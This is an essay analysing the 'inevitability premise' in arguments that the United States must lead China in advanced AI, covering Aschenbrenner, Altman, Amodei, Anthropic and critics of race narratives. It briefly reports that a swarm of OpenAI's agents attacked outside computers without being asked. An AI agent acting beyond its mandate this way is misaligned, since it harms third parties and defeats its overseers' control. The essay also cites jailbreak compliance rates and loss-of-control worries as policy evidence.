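# The inevitability premise behind the claim that a democracy must lead in advanced AI

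## The claim that a democracy must lead, and what it assumes

Many American officials and AI executives hold that a democracy, in practice the United States, must lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence, because otherwise an authoritarian state, in practice China, will. Politicians in both parties share this view. In a farewell address in January 2025, Joe Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical study that collects such remarks, cites Biden's words along with a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. When a reporter in Ireland asked Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to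 ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

A few actors do most of the arguing and the building. On the American side they are the federal government and a small number of companies, usually called labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which operate under the authority of the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The United States tries to hold them back mainly through export controls, with which it and its allies limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of these chips, so withholding them can slow a competitor. The gap is fairly small. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported in June that David Sacks, formerly the White House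 "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months.

In its plainest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will be so powerful that the state ahead in it will set the rules for everyone else.
2. If no democracy takes that position, an authoritarian state will.
3. A world under an authoritarian state's rules would be much worse than a world under a democracy's.
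4. So a democracy must lead.

The first premise is close to official American doctrine. On the government's web page for its *AI Action Plan*, officials write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a broader version, in which the values of whichever country gains a decisive lead in the technology, the United States or China, spread by themselves.

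The third premise draws on a fear of what an authoritarian government could do with such power. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, did much to spread the argument. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warned that authoritarians could use superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to conquer the world and to gain total control at home. Those are separate dangers. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarianism describes how a country is governed internally, and that a state that represses its own citizens does not necessarily threaten those of other countries.

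The third premise also makes the argument a moral one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes the view that racing serves a nation's own interest from the view that a nation ought to race because its victory would be much better for the world. Any government, including China's, could use the self-interested argument, but a government can use the moral one only if it thinks its dominance would be good for other people too.

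### The charge of hegemony

The argument is usually made in answer to the accusation that a Western lead in AI is itself a bid for hegemony. That accusation is still being made. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down and Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the eventual need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

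People who give the standard answer can accept that a commanding lead would give the United States great power over other countries. They argue that somebody is going to hold that power, and that a democracy is better than a dictatorship. This is a plea of necessity, so it depends on the claim that somebody will hold the power anyway. A sober passenger who grabs the steering wheel of a moving bus can be excused if the driver has collapsed and the only other person reaching for it is drunk, but if the driver is fine, the passenger is hijacking the bus.

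The answer "better us than them" works only if some state will inevitably dominate through advanced AI and the only choice is which one. This assumption is the inevitability premise. Without it, an American bid for dominance needs another defense, because the answer leaves out the outcome in which no state dominates.

### A lead is less than dominance

A state has a lead when, at a given time, it has more capable AI than a rival, or more of the means to build it. It has dominance when it can impose its will on other states despite their resistance. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for a state "to achieve complete world domination".

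A country can have a lead and still be far from able to dictate terms. The United States leads now, by Sacks's estimate, but it plainly cannot dictate terms to Beijing. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that even being "much more powerful" than an opponent may not be enough. He cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger country failed to install or keep the government it wanted.

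How much power a lead gives depends on the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts the American invention of stealth bombers, which left enemies with slightly worse planes, with that of nuclear weapons, which left them with ordinary bombs. The first kind of lead is an edge, but the second may be close to mastery, at least until others catch up. The claim that a democracy must lead in advanced AI does not establish which kind of lead AI would give.

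In public statements, "lead" becomes "dominate" with little argument in between. The clearest official case is Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025. Its purpose section is about retaining "global leadership", and the policy section immediately after it commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). By that July, Trump was calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", in a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. News agencies use similar language. IANS's July 2026 report *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) describes the United States as needing to stay ahead of China "in the race to dominate artificial intelligence". Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which objects that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, moves from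 asking that democracies lead to praising their "tools for AI dominance".

Some of this is surely loose talk, since a politician who promises dominance in an industry may mean only market share. But Amodei means military dominance. A Chinese lead, according to Amodei's September essay, would leave projects tied to the CCP "in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Bauschard, who teaches debate, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter attack and stay competitive, but calls this an incomplete chain of argument and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

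Those questions matter because evidence about a lead is much easier to find than evidence about dominance. A reader can accept that China might overtake the United States on some measure next year without accepting anything about conquest. The two claims also lead to different policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary on an earlier round of this debate favored American leadership but cautioned that "Leading, however, does not mean winning", and questioned whether anyone could say what winning would consist of. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that a race has an end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would supply an end state. Without that advantage, coming second is much less frightening, since the loser can still resist and may catch up.

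### Three claims inside the premise

The inevitability premise is really three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The dominance claim is that advanced AI will let one state dominate the rest. *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, an article in the *Washington Examiner*, assumes this and says that "there is no second place" in the contest. It criticizes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for saying that it "does not matter" whether China or the United States gets there first.

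The claim that a democracy must lead in advanced AI assumes that whoever leads will dominate the rest. A baker might reason the same way if he mortgaged his house to buy a better oven before his competitor did, fearing that the competitor would otherwise own the street. But a better oven sells only a few more loaves. The slower baker would lose some customers and buy the same oven a few months later, and neither would own more than a bakery. If AI is like the oven, a democracy that comes second loses money and influence but is not dominated, so it can weigh that loss against the dangers of hurrying.

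The independence claim is that the rival will pursue dominance whatever the democracy does. An everyday example is two colleagues, Ann and Ben, who want the same promotion. Ann stays at the office until nine every night because she is sure Ben will. If Ben would stay regardless, her reasoning is sound enough. But if he stays because he can see the light on in her room, her late nights help keep him there, and "I must, because he will" is no longer a good reason, since he might go home at six if she did.

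The no-alternative claim is that no balance, agreement or other arrangement can prevent one state from dominating. The dominance and independence claims do not imply it. In an analogous case, two farms share a well, and whoever locks the pump controls the other farm. Each farmer would take the key if it were available, whatever the other did. Counterparts of both claims hold for the farms, but neither farmer has to rule the other. They can fit two padlocks, so that the pump runs only when both farmers unlock it, or leave the key with someone in the village they both trust.

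Some international proposals would bind both the United States and China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves China permanently second, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If such a deal held, neither side would dominate. A world without a dominant state could still be a bad one. Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei also warns of a world split into several autocratic spheres, each using AI to watch and repress its own population. Anyone who fears that outcome already accepts that there are possibilities other than dominance by one democracy or one authoritarian state.

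Other writers divide the argument differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind racing: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that an actor who controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. The last assumption is weaker than the independence claim, since a rival may be likely to race only because of what its opponent is doing. Mateusz separates the claim that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that trying for one is its best bet even after China reacts. The second claim includes the no-alternative claim, because a best bet must be better than diplomacy as well as surrender. Mateusz adds that advocates usually argue only for this last claim and leave the others implicit.

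### What "they will" can mean

"If we don't, they will," when said about China, can mean at least three things, which differ in how China's conduct depends on the democracy's.

| Meaning of "they will" | Does the rival pursue dominance if the democracy seeks a lead? | Does it if the democracy holds back? |
|---|---|---|
| They will whatever we do | Yes | Yes |
| They will if we hold back | No | Yes |
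| They will because we are trying | Yes | No |

Ben's presence in the office is consistent with any row. He may always work until nine. He may be someone who gives up on the promotion while Ann looks unbeatable and starts staying late the week she slackens. Or he may be there because she is.

The independence claim is that "they will whatever we do." According to Mateusz, this is the more common line among advocates of racing, who argue that China would race anyway, so diplomacy is pointless. If inevitability means only this, the race is a fixed background fact, and seeking the lead (through faster development, larger investment and denying the rival chips) is purely a response to it.

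"They will if we hold back" also supports lead-seeking, but for a different reason. On this view, a strong American effort discourages China, so its defenders need to explain why China would give up when it is behind instead of trying harder. This claim about China's effort is easy to confuse with a claim about who would be ahead. According to Bauschard, Amodei's essay warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead. That could be true even if American restraint did not change what China was trying to do or how hard it tried.

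If the premise means "they will because we are trying", then seeking the lead produces some of the danger used to justify it. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observes that Chinese leaders also hear American talk of a race, and describes that talk as "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly urges Washington to avoid "provoking a race that all humanity could lose".

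The relationship is probably a matter of degree, so two probabilities describe it better than a yes or no. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pursues dominance if the democracy seeks a lead, and *q* the chance that it does so if the democracy holds back. The independence claim is that *p* and *q* are equal and high. Seeking a lead deters the rival if *q* is larger than *p* and provokes it if *p* is larger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 80% and *q* is 50%. Someone who says the rival may well pursue dominance anyway would have a point, since the chance is even if the democracy holds back, but so would someone who says the democracy is making things worse, since seeking a lead raises that chance by 30 percentage points.

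Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race "no matter what happens". They think no real opponent is like that. China's present behavior alone cannot show whether it is such an opponent. The United States already seeks a lead through heavy investment and export controls, so one would expect a determined Chinese effort today whether China would race regardless or is racing because the United States is. The two possibilities differ only in what China would do if the United States held back.

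## The case that someone will dominate and it had better be a democracy

People who argue for a democratic lead usually start from how powerful they expect AI to become, rather than from a theory of what China would do in other circumstances. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei compared the AI that companies hope to build to a new country of ten million Nobel-level scientists living in a data center. If a government could own such a thing, at least one authoritarian government would very likely try to, and it would be hard not to care who got there first.

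That intuition is reasonable. Since 2024 its defenders have built several arguments on it, some of which depend much more on the inevitability premise than others.

### The arguments of 2024

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner made the military argument by comparing a gap in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far newer technology wrecked a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He argued that superintelligent AI would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a country only a year or two behind could be as outclassed as Iraq was. He thought this might hold even against a nuclear power, because new sensors and drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers before it fired them. If they couldn't, China's nuclear weapons would limit what the United States could force China to do, whatever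 its lead in AI.

Aschenbrenner also distrusted treaties. If two closely matched states agreed to hold back, either could break the agreement with a secret sprint, and a few months might be enough to win. He wanted the United States to pull clearly ahead before offering China a deal, in which China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

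Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the choice most starkly in a *Washington Post* article that July. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would advance an AI that spreads its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power, and that "there is no third option." Altman asserted this no-alternative claim more than he argued for it. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, and China's goal of leading by 2030, but those show only that rivals want to lead. He also called for continuing dialogue with China, which suggests he did not think the two outcomes were quite so separate.

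In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offered a plan more than a prediction. Under what he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then hold military superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the bargain and giving up the competition.

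This plan does not fit the independence claim, because China would never take the bargain if it would pursue dominance whatever the democracies did. The entente relies on deterrence, since it assumes that China will compete while it has a chance and stop once the democracies are strong enough.

### What officials and executives say now

The American government makes the case most bluntly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by describing a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. The comparison is odd in an argument about dominance, since the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades after the United States beat it to the moon.

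By the autumn of 2026 some officials were predicting a more final outcome. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named a Chinese lead as the country's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The article reporting that remark, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, adds that Trump has aimed similar warnings largely at people who want to slow AI or restrict data centers. Trump took the same line that month in a burst of posts on Truth Social, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised his instincts for doing so. Some executives talk this way too. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China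 and Russia own AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

Amodei's published arguments show his reasoning much better than slogans do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that annoyed Beijing, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

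The lead over China limits this slowdown. In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei warns that if China led, it could dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones, and that Chinese projects would also take the risks American companies are trying to avoid. On his account, a Chinese lead is therefore dangerous whether or not China manages to control what it builds. Bauschard points out that Amodei also wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger".

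In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and outlined laws to slow American companies. He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he no longer treated China as a reason to hurry. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

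### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic set out the most detailed version of the case in its May 2026 paper *2028*. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chinese labs had plenty of talent, energy and data but too few chips. According to Anthropic, they kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in data centers abroad, and using "distillation", in which a lab uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and trains its own model on them. If the US government closed these routes, Anthropic thought it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

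In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Washington does close them. When an American lab releases a major advance in 2028, nobody in China has anything comparable until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, and Chinese firms find customers only among a few autocracies. The lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation. It also reinforces itself, because countries want to join the stronger coalition, and a larger coalition has more customers and more say over the rules.

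In the scenario Anthropic fears, Washington does little and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and its army. Chinese military hackers break into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

Anthropic calls this an "authoritarian triumph" in its introduction and mentions China overtaking America. The detailed scenario doesn't go that far. In it, China is slightly behind on models, ahead on adoption and influential in some markets, but it doesn't dominate anyone. This looks like a world with two strong powers, an outcome that the choice between democratic and authoritarian dominance leaves out. The paper contains no scenario in which China has a commanding lead, although that is what most people fear when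 they hear the argument.

Anthropic has good reasons to dislike even a world of two equals. The best is that AI could make repression easier. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot their opponents, and these people are expensive and sometimes refuse. AI could do much of their work. Anthropic cites China's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as an early example, and warns that exports of such tools have helped other autocrats. Its other reason is military. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and chain them together on its own. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost twenty times as many security bugs in a month as they usually did. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into systems that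 nobody had yet repaired. This partly answers Bauschard's question about which capabilities a lead would be in, and it shows how a lead of a few months could matter even if it didn't allow any country to conquer another.

The worry about repression applies to democracies too, since an elected government with automated police would have fewer people who could refuse an order. Amodei accepts this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes his January 2026 essay as drawing absolute limits against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. In a June essay he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These limits make a democratic lead easier to defend to the citizens of democracies, but they offer less to anyone in Beijing, because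 Amodei also wrote in January that democracies should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

### One winner or a contest that never ends

Anthropic expects a continuing struggle over who makes the best models, who uses them at home, who sells them abroad, and whose politics stays stable through the upheaval. Aschenbrenner and Bessent expect something closer to a final result. These authors therefore rely on the three component claims to very different degrees.

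| Source | Dominance claim | Independence claim | No-alternative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it until the US is clearly winning |
| Altman, 2024 | Needs a mild form: one bloc shapes AI for all | Assumes it | States it outright |
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Needs it, for the coalition | Conflicts with it | Needs only that the entente is the best bet |
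| Bessent, 2026 | Needs it | Leaves it unargued | Leaves it unargued |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Does not need it | Needs a mild form: China will keep up if it can | Does not need it |
| Amodei's essays, autumn 2026 | Needs it, for a Chinese lead | Needs it if American companies slow too much | Conflicts with it, since he backs talks |

If one state will win and permanently subjugate the others, a country should accept large dangers to avoid coming second, including some chance of losing control of its own AI. But anyone who predicts a single winner has to show that one state could subdue a nuclear-armed rival.

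A lasting contest over rules is much more plausible than domination by one country, but it justifies less haste and doesn't depend on the inevitability premise. Countries have competed over trade rules and technical standards for generations without assuming that one of them must end up ruling the others.

Anthropic makes the modest prediction but keeps some of the urgency of the bold one. It rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, yet it also writes of locking in a lead and of what may be a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". These views are compatible if a lead compounds. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better methods, and better models increasingly help to build the next ones. If those gains compound, the leader draws further away each year until the follower can no longer catch up, even without a finish line. But this brings back the dominance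 claim, because a contest is effectively over once one side can never catch up.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. This is a bit unfair on one point, because Anthropic does address the worry that export controls push China to build its own chips. It replies that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls. Anthropic says much less about whether seeking a "commanding" lead would change how hard China tries at AI as a whole.

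### Why a large lead might calm the race

Amodei argues that a large lead would make the race less reckless, which would give people who fear a reckless race a reason to support trying to win it.

Amodei argues that when two rivals are level, both press on because each knows that a pause would put it behind. Politicians who propose safety laws are told that China will jump ahead if America slows down, an objection Amodei called "absolutely correct" in the interview with ChinaTalk. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race would skip tests before releasing their models. Amodei suggested that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its systems safe and still be in front. Aschenbrenner had similarly argued that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety while a two-year lead leaves some.

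Suppose both sides normally advance at the same speed, and the leader is *L* months ahead when it stops for *s* months while the rival carries on. The leader then restarts with a lead of *L* − *s* months. Amodei's example has *L* = 24 and *s* = 6, which leaves 18 months. With the six to nine months that Sacks estimated in June 2026, the same pause leaves zero to three months. Slowing down uses up less of the lead than stopping for the same period. A leader working at a fraction *f* of its normal speed uses up its lead after *L*/(1 − *f*) months, so at half speed an eight-month lead lasts sixteen months.

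This calculation may overstate how quickly the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. If Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, slower American progress would leave them less to copy and so slow them down too.

It also matters whether a country gets its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide, so Amodei prefers export controls, which widen the gap without hurrying anyone at home. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that the company asked for tighter controls again in July. So the calming argument is a poor defense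 of building faster, although people often use "we must lead" to defend that policy. Amodei himself was tentative about the argument and granted in 2025 that the whole approach "may be futile".

Whether the available lead is long enough depends on how much time safety needs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is optimistic. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, and that measuring the lead in months understates it. As AI systems take over more of the research, extra chips do the work of extra researchers, so the country with more chips can slow down at the frontier and still get more done. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon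 as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would fall back on using the lead only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race "come what may".

A leader who is far enough ahead to slow down may choose not to. When Trump was asked about a slowdown in September, he gave America's lead as a reason to keep going. That is the opposite of what the calming argument predicts, though one president's answer to a reporter doesn't refute it. Anthropic, by contrast, said in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on its competitors (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*).

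Anthropic had to ask because American companies are also racing each other. A two-year American lead over China wouldn't make OpenAI less worried about Google. Amodei answers that a single law can bind every American company but can't bind both America and China. That seems right, but it means that a lead reduces the pressure to race only if Congress also acts.

Another argument for a lead is that Chinese labs are careless and nobody should want them in front. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also reports that, under a common technique for tricking models, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Shultz complains that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. The figures are evidence of weak safeguards against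 misuse, but they don't measure how well a lab controls its own systems. American labs have a poor record on control too. Amodei's case for slowing down rests on the attack by OpenAI's agents, and he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

### Why governments may have little choice

All these arguments rest on an older idea, that competition between states leaves them little freedom to refuse a powerful technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later worked at Google DeepMind, set it out carefully in the 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. Scholars mostly use the phrase as an insult, because it seems to give machines a will of their own and leave out human choice. Dafoe showed how something close to it could be true even though people make all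 the choices.

He called the mechanism "military-economic adaptationism", and it resembles natural selection. Societies make different choices about technology for many reasons, including religion, habit and the interests of whoever is in charge. Societies that choose technologies that bring more wealth or military strength tend to defeat or outgrow the others, unless the others copy them. Eventually nearly every surviving society has those technologies, which makes their adoption look inevitable.

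While no foreign power threatened Japan, for example, its rulers could choose to let gunmaking stagnate, and they did so for some two centuries. They modernized in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe's theory allows for this, since he held that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions. The scale of the analysis matters most, because individual decisions can look open even when the long course of history does not.

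This is the best support for the independence claim, because any government in China's position would face the same pressure, whether or not anyone in Beijing is wicked. Amodei reasons this way when he describes the two countries as living in "Hobbesian international anarchy", meaning that no higher authority can make either keep its promises, and expects them to race "by default".

But the theory is not enough to support the inevitability premise. It predicts that powerful technologies spread to many states, which is nearly the opposite of one state keeping them to itself. Selection also works over generations, while the argument for a democratic lead concerns the next few years, when a handful of leaders will make decisions that could go either way. And competition rewards only technologies that strengthen their owners, so a state gains nothing from building an AI early if it cannot control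 it.

The competitive pressure acts on Washington as much as on Beijing, so American conduct is part of the pressure on China. Dafoe's mechanism can explain why both countries race without implying that either would race if the other did not.

### Choosing the risks but not the race

Amodei begins his November essay by rejecting the idea that building AI is like throwing dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the size of the risk is "something we could change with our actions". Yet he treats authoritarian development as something democracies must get ahead of, which leaves him open to an obvious objection. If the danger depends on choices made by AI's builders and "the societies that govern it", then China is one of those societies, and what it does should also be treated as a choice that could change.

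He also supports talks with Beijing, which further complicates his position. He wants the United States to seek to coordinate on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the White House for steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Xiang Ligang objected to this combination. Stan reports that another Chinese critic, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic also competes commercially with Chinese models.

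The best reply on Amodei's behalf is that people control their own conduct but can only predict other people's. A man can store his fireworks safely and still think his neighbor probably won't. It is consistent for him to talk to the neighbor and also buy a fire extinguisher. Similarly, Amodei can change what Anthropic does, and Congress can change what American companies do, but neither controls what China does.

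This reply fits what Amodei has said about cooperation. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" but thought the United States should try. He guessed that agreements might make things 10% safer, and that convincing evidence of danger to every country might change both governments' minds. In December 2026 he said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major powers joined, though he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). It is consistent to think that China will probably race, prepare for that, and still look for a way to avoid it.

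This reply weakens the claim from "inevitably" to "probably". If evidence or an agreement could change China's behavior, so could other things, including how the United States behaves in the meantime. Anthropic thinks a large American lead helps, since the prospects for talks are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Beijing might bargain more readily from weakness, but it might also refuse to sign anything that locks in that weakness, as Salib expects, and work harder to overcome it.

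## The case that talk of an inevitable race helps to cause it

Amodei and Anthropic treat the race with China as something they have observed and must respond to. Their critics think people who keep announcing the race are helping to start it. They borrow the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy from the sociologist Robert Merton, who defined it in a 1948 essay as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

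Merton's best-known example was a bank run. A rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Each depositor who believes the rumor sensibly withdraws his savings, and because the bank has lent out most of its deposits, the simultaneous withdrawals make it fail. The people who spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. Merton also gave war as an example. Two governments that think war between them is inevitable will respond to each other's moves, build up their weapons, and perhaps end up at war.

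In the AI version, the false belief is the independence claim, that China will pursue dominance whatever the United States does. Suppose Chinese leaders actually want AI mainly for factories and hospitals. American officials believe China wants to use it to rule the world, so they spend heavily on AI and ban chip sales to China. Chinese leaders take this as a sign that the United States wants to dominate them, and start an all-out effort they had not been planning. American officials then point out that China is racing, just as they said it would.

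Talk of an inevitable race could help bring about only part of the inevitability premise. It could push China into racing and destroy the trust that an agreement would need, which would bring the no-alternative claim closer to the truth. But it could not make the dominance claim true. Whether a superintelligent AI could find every Chinese submarine, for example, depends on oceans and sensors, and predictions don't change those. Two countries could therefore talk themselves into racing for dominance even if neither could achieve it.

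### From a warning to an accusation

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The distinction is useful because a narrative can do harm even when nobody is racing. The researchers worried that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely. But they also wrote that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", and gave China's ambitions for global leadership as an example. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, went a little further. It argued that the narrative of an AI arms race rested on a mistaken view of AI's risks and created new risks.

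In the 2024 Palladium article, Grace Werner asked what Chinese leaders would do if they believed the American labs' claim that a country left behind in AI will be permanently at the mercy of the country in the lead. They could try much harder to catch up. If they thought they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, perhaps by seizing Taiwan. Either response would convince Americans that they had been right to worry and lead them to speed up in turn.

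Werner agreed that AI is too powerful a technology to let rivals have the advantage, and she allowed that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed while the United States lagged behind. But she argued that China was about a year behind at the time, so the alarm was more likely to create the danger than to avert it.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh dropped his earlier caution and argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reasoning: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, is real but mostly between American companies. He and Kristy Loke, an independent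 researcher, made the same case in The Wire China, adding that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the independence claim but not the dominance claim. He grants that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. He also worries that people who talk about the race mean different things by it. Some expect superintelligence, while others see AI as an ordinary technology in an ordinary rivalry, yet both groups can support some of the same policies. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had disagreed this much about what a bomb could do.

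Rendall and colleagues took up the argument in October 2026, writing that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that China "may feel compelled" to join one if the story takes hold. They say that China isn't obviously racing, "at any rate in public". They note that the United States has not behaved like a determined racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened chip controls and now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

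These authors agree, but their views are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of the works, and Rendall and colleagues cite Werner's article for the claim that the narrative could push China into racing. Werner reasoned about what Chinese leaders would do if they believed the American labs, but did not show that the leaders believed them. The causal claim, plausible in 2024, is still a prediction.

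The critics' main claims are also in tension. They say that China isn't racing to AGI, and that American talk of a race could make it start. But some Americans have been talking this way since 2017. If China still isn't racing after nine years, the talk has been very slow to have the effect the critics warn of.

The best answer is that talk of a race can't start one until Chinese leaders believe that AGI is near, and they don't yet believe it. That may well be right. But if they come to believe it, it will probably be because of what they see AI do, and American speeches may have little to do with it. They might then race even if nobody in Washington had ever talked about a race.

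### Who gains from the story

Part of the case against the race story concerns the people who tell it. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, gives the fullest account of them. It traces what technology companies have said about China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and what the companies were asking for at the time. Liu drew on it for the Transformer article about Silicon Valley and Washington.

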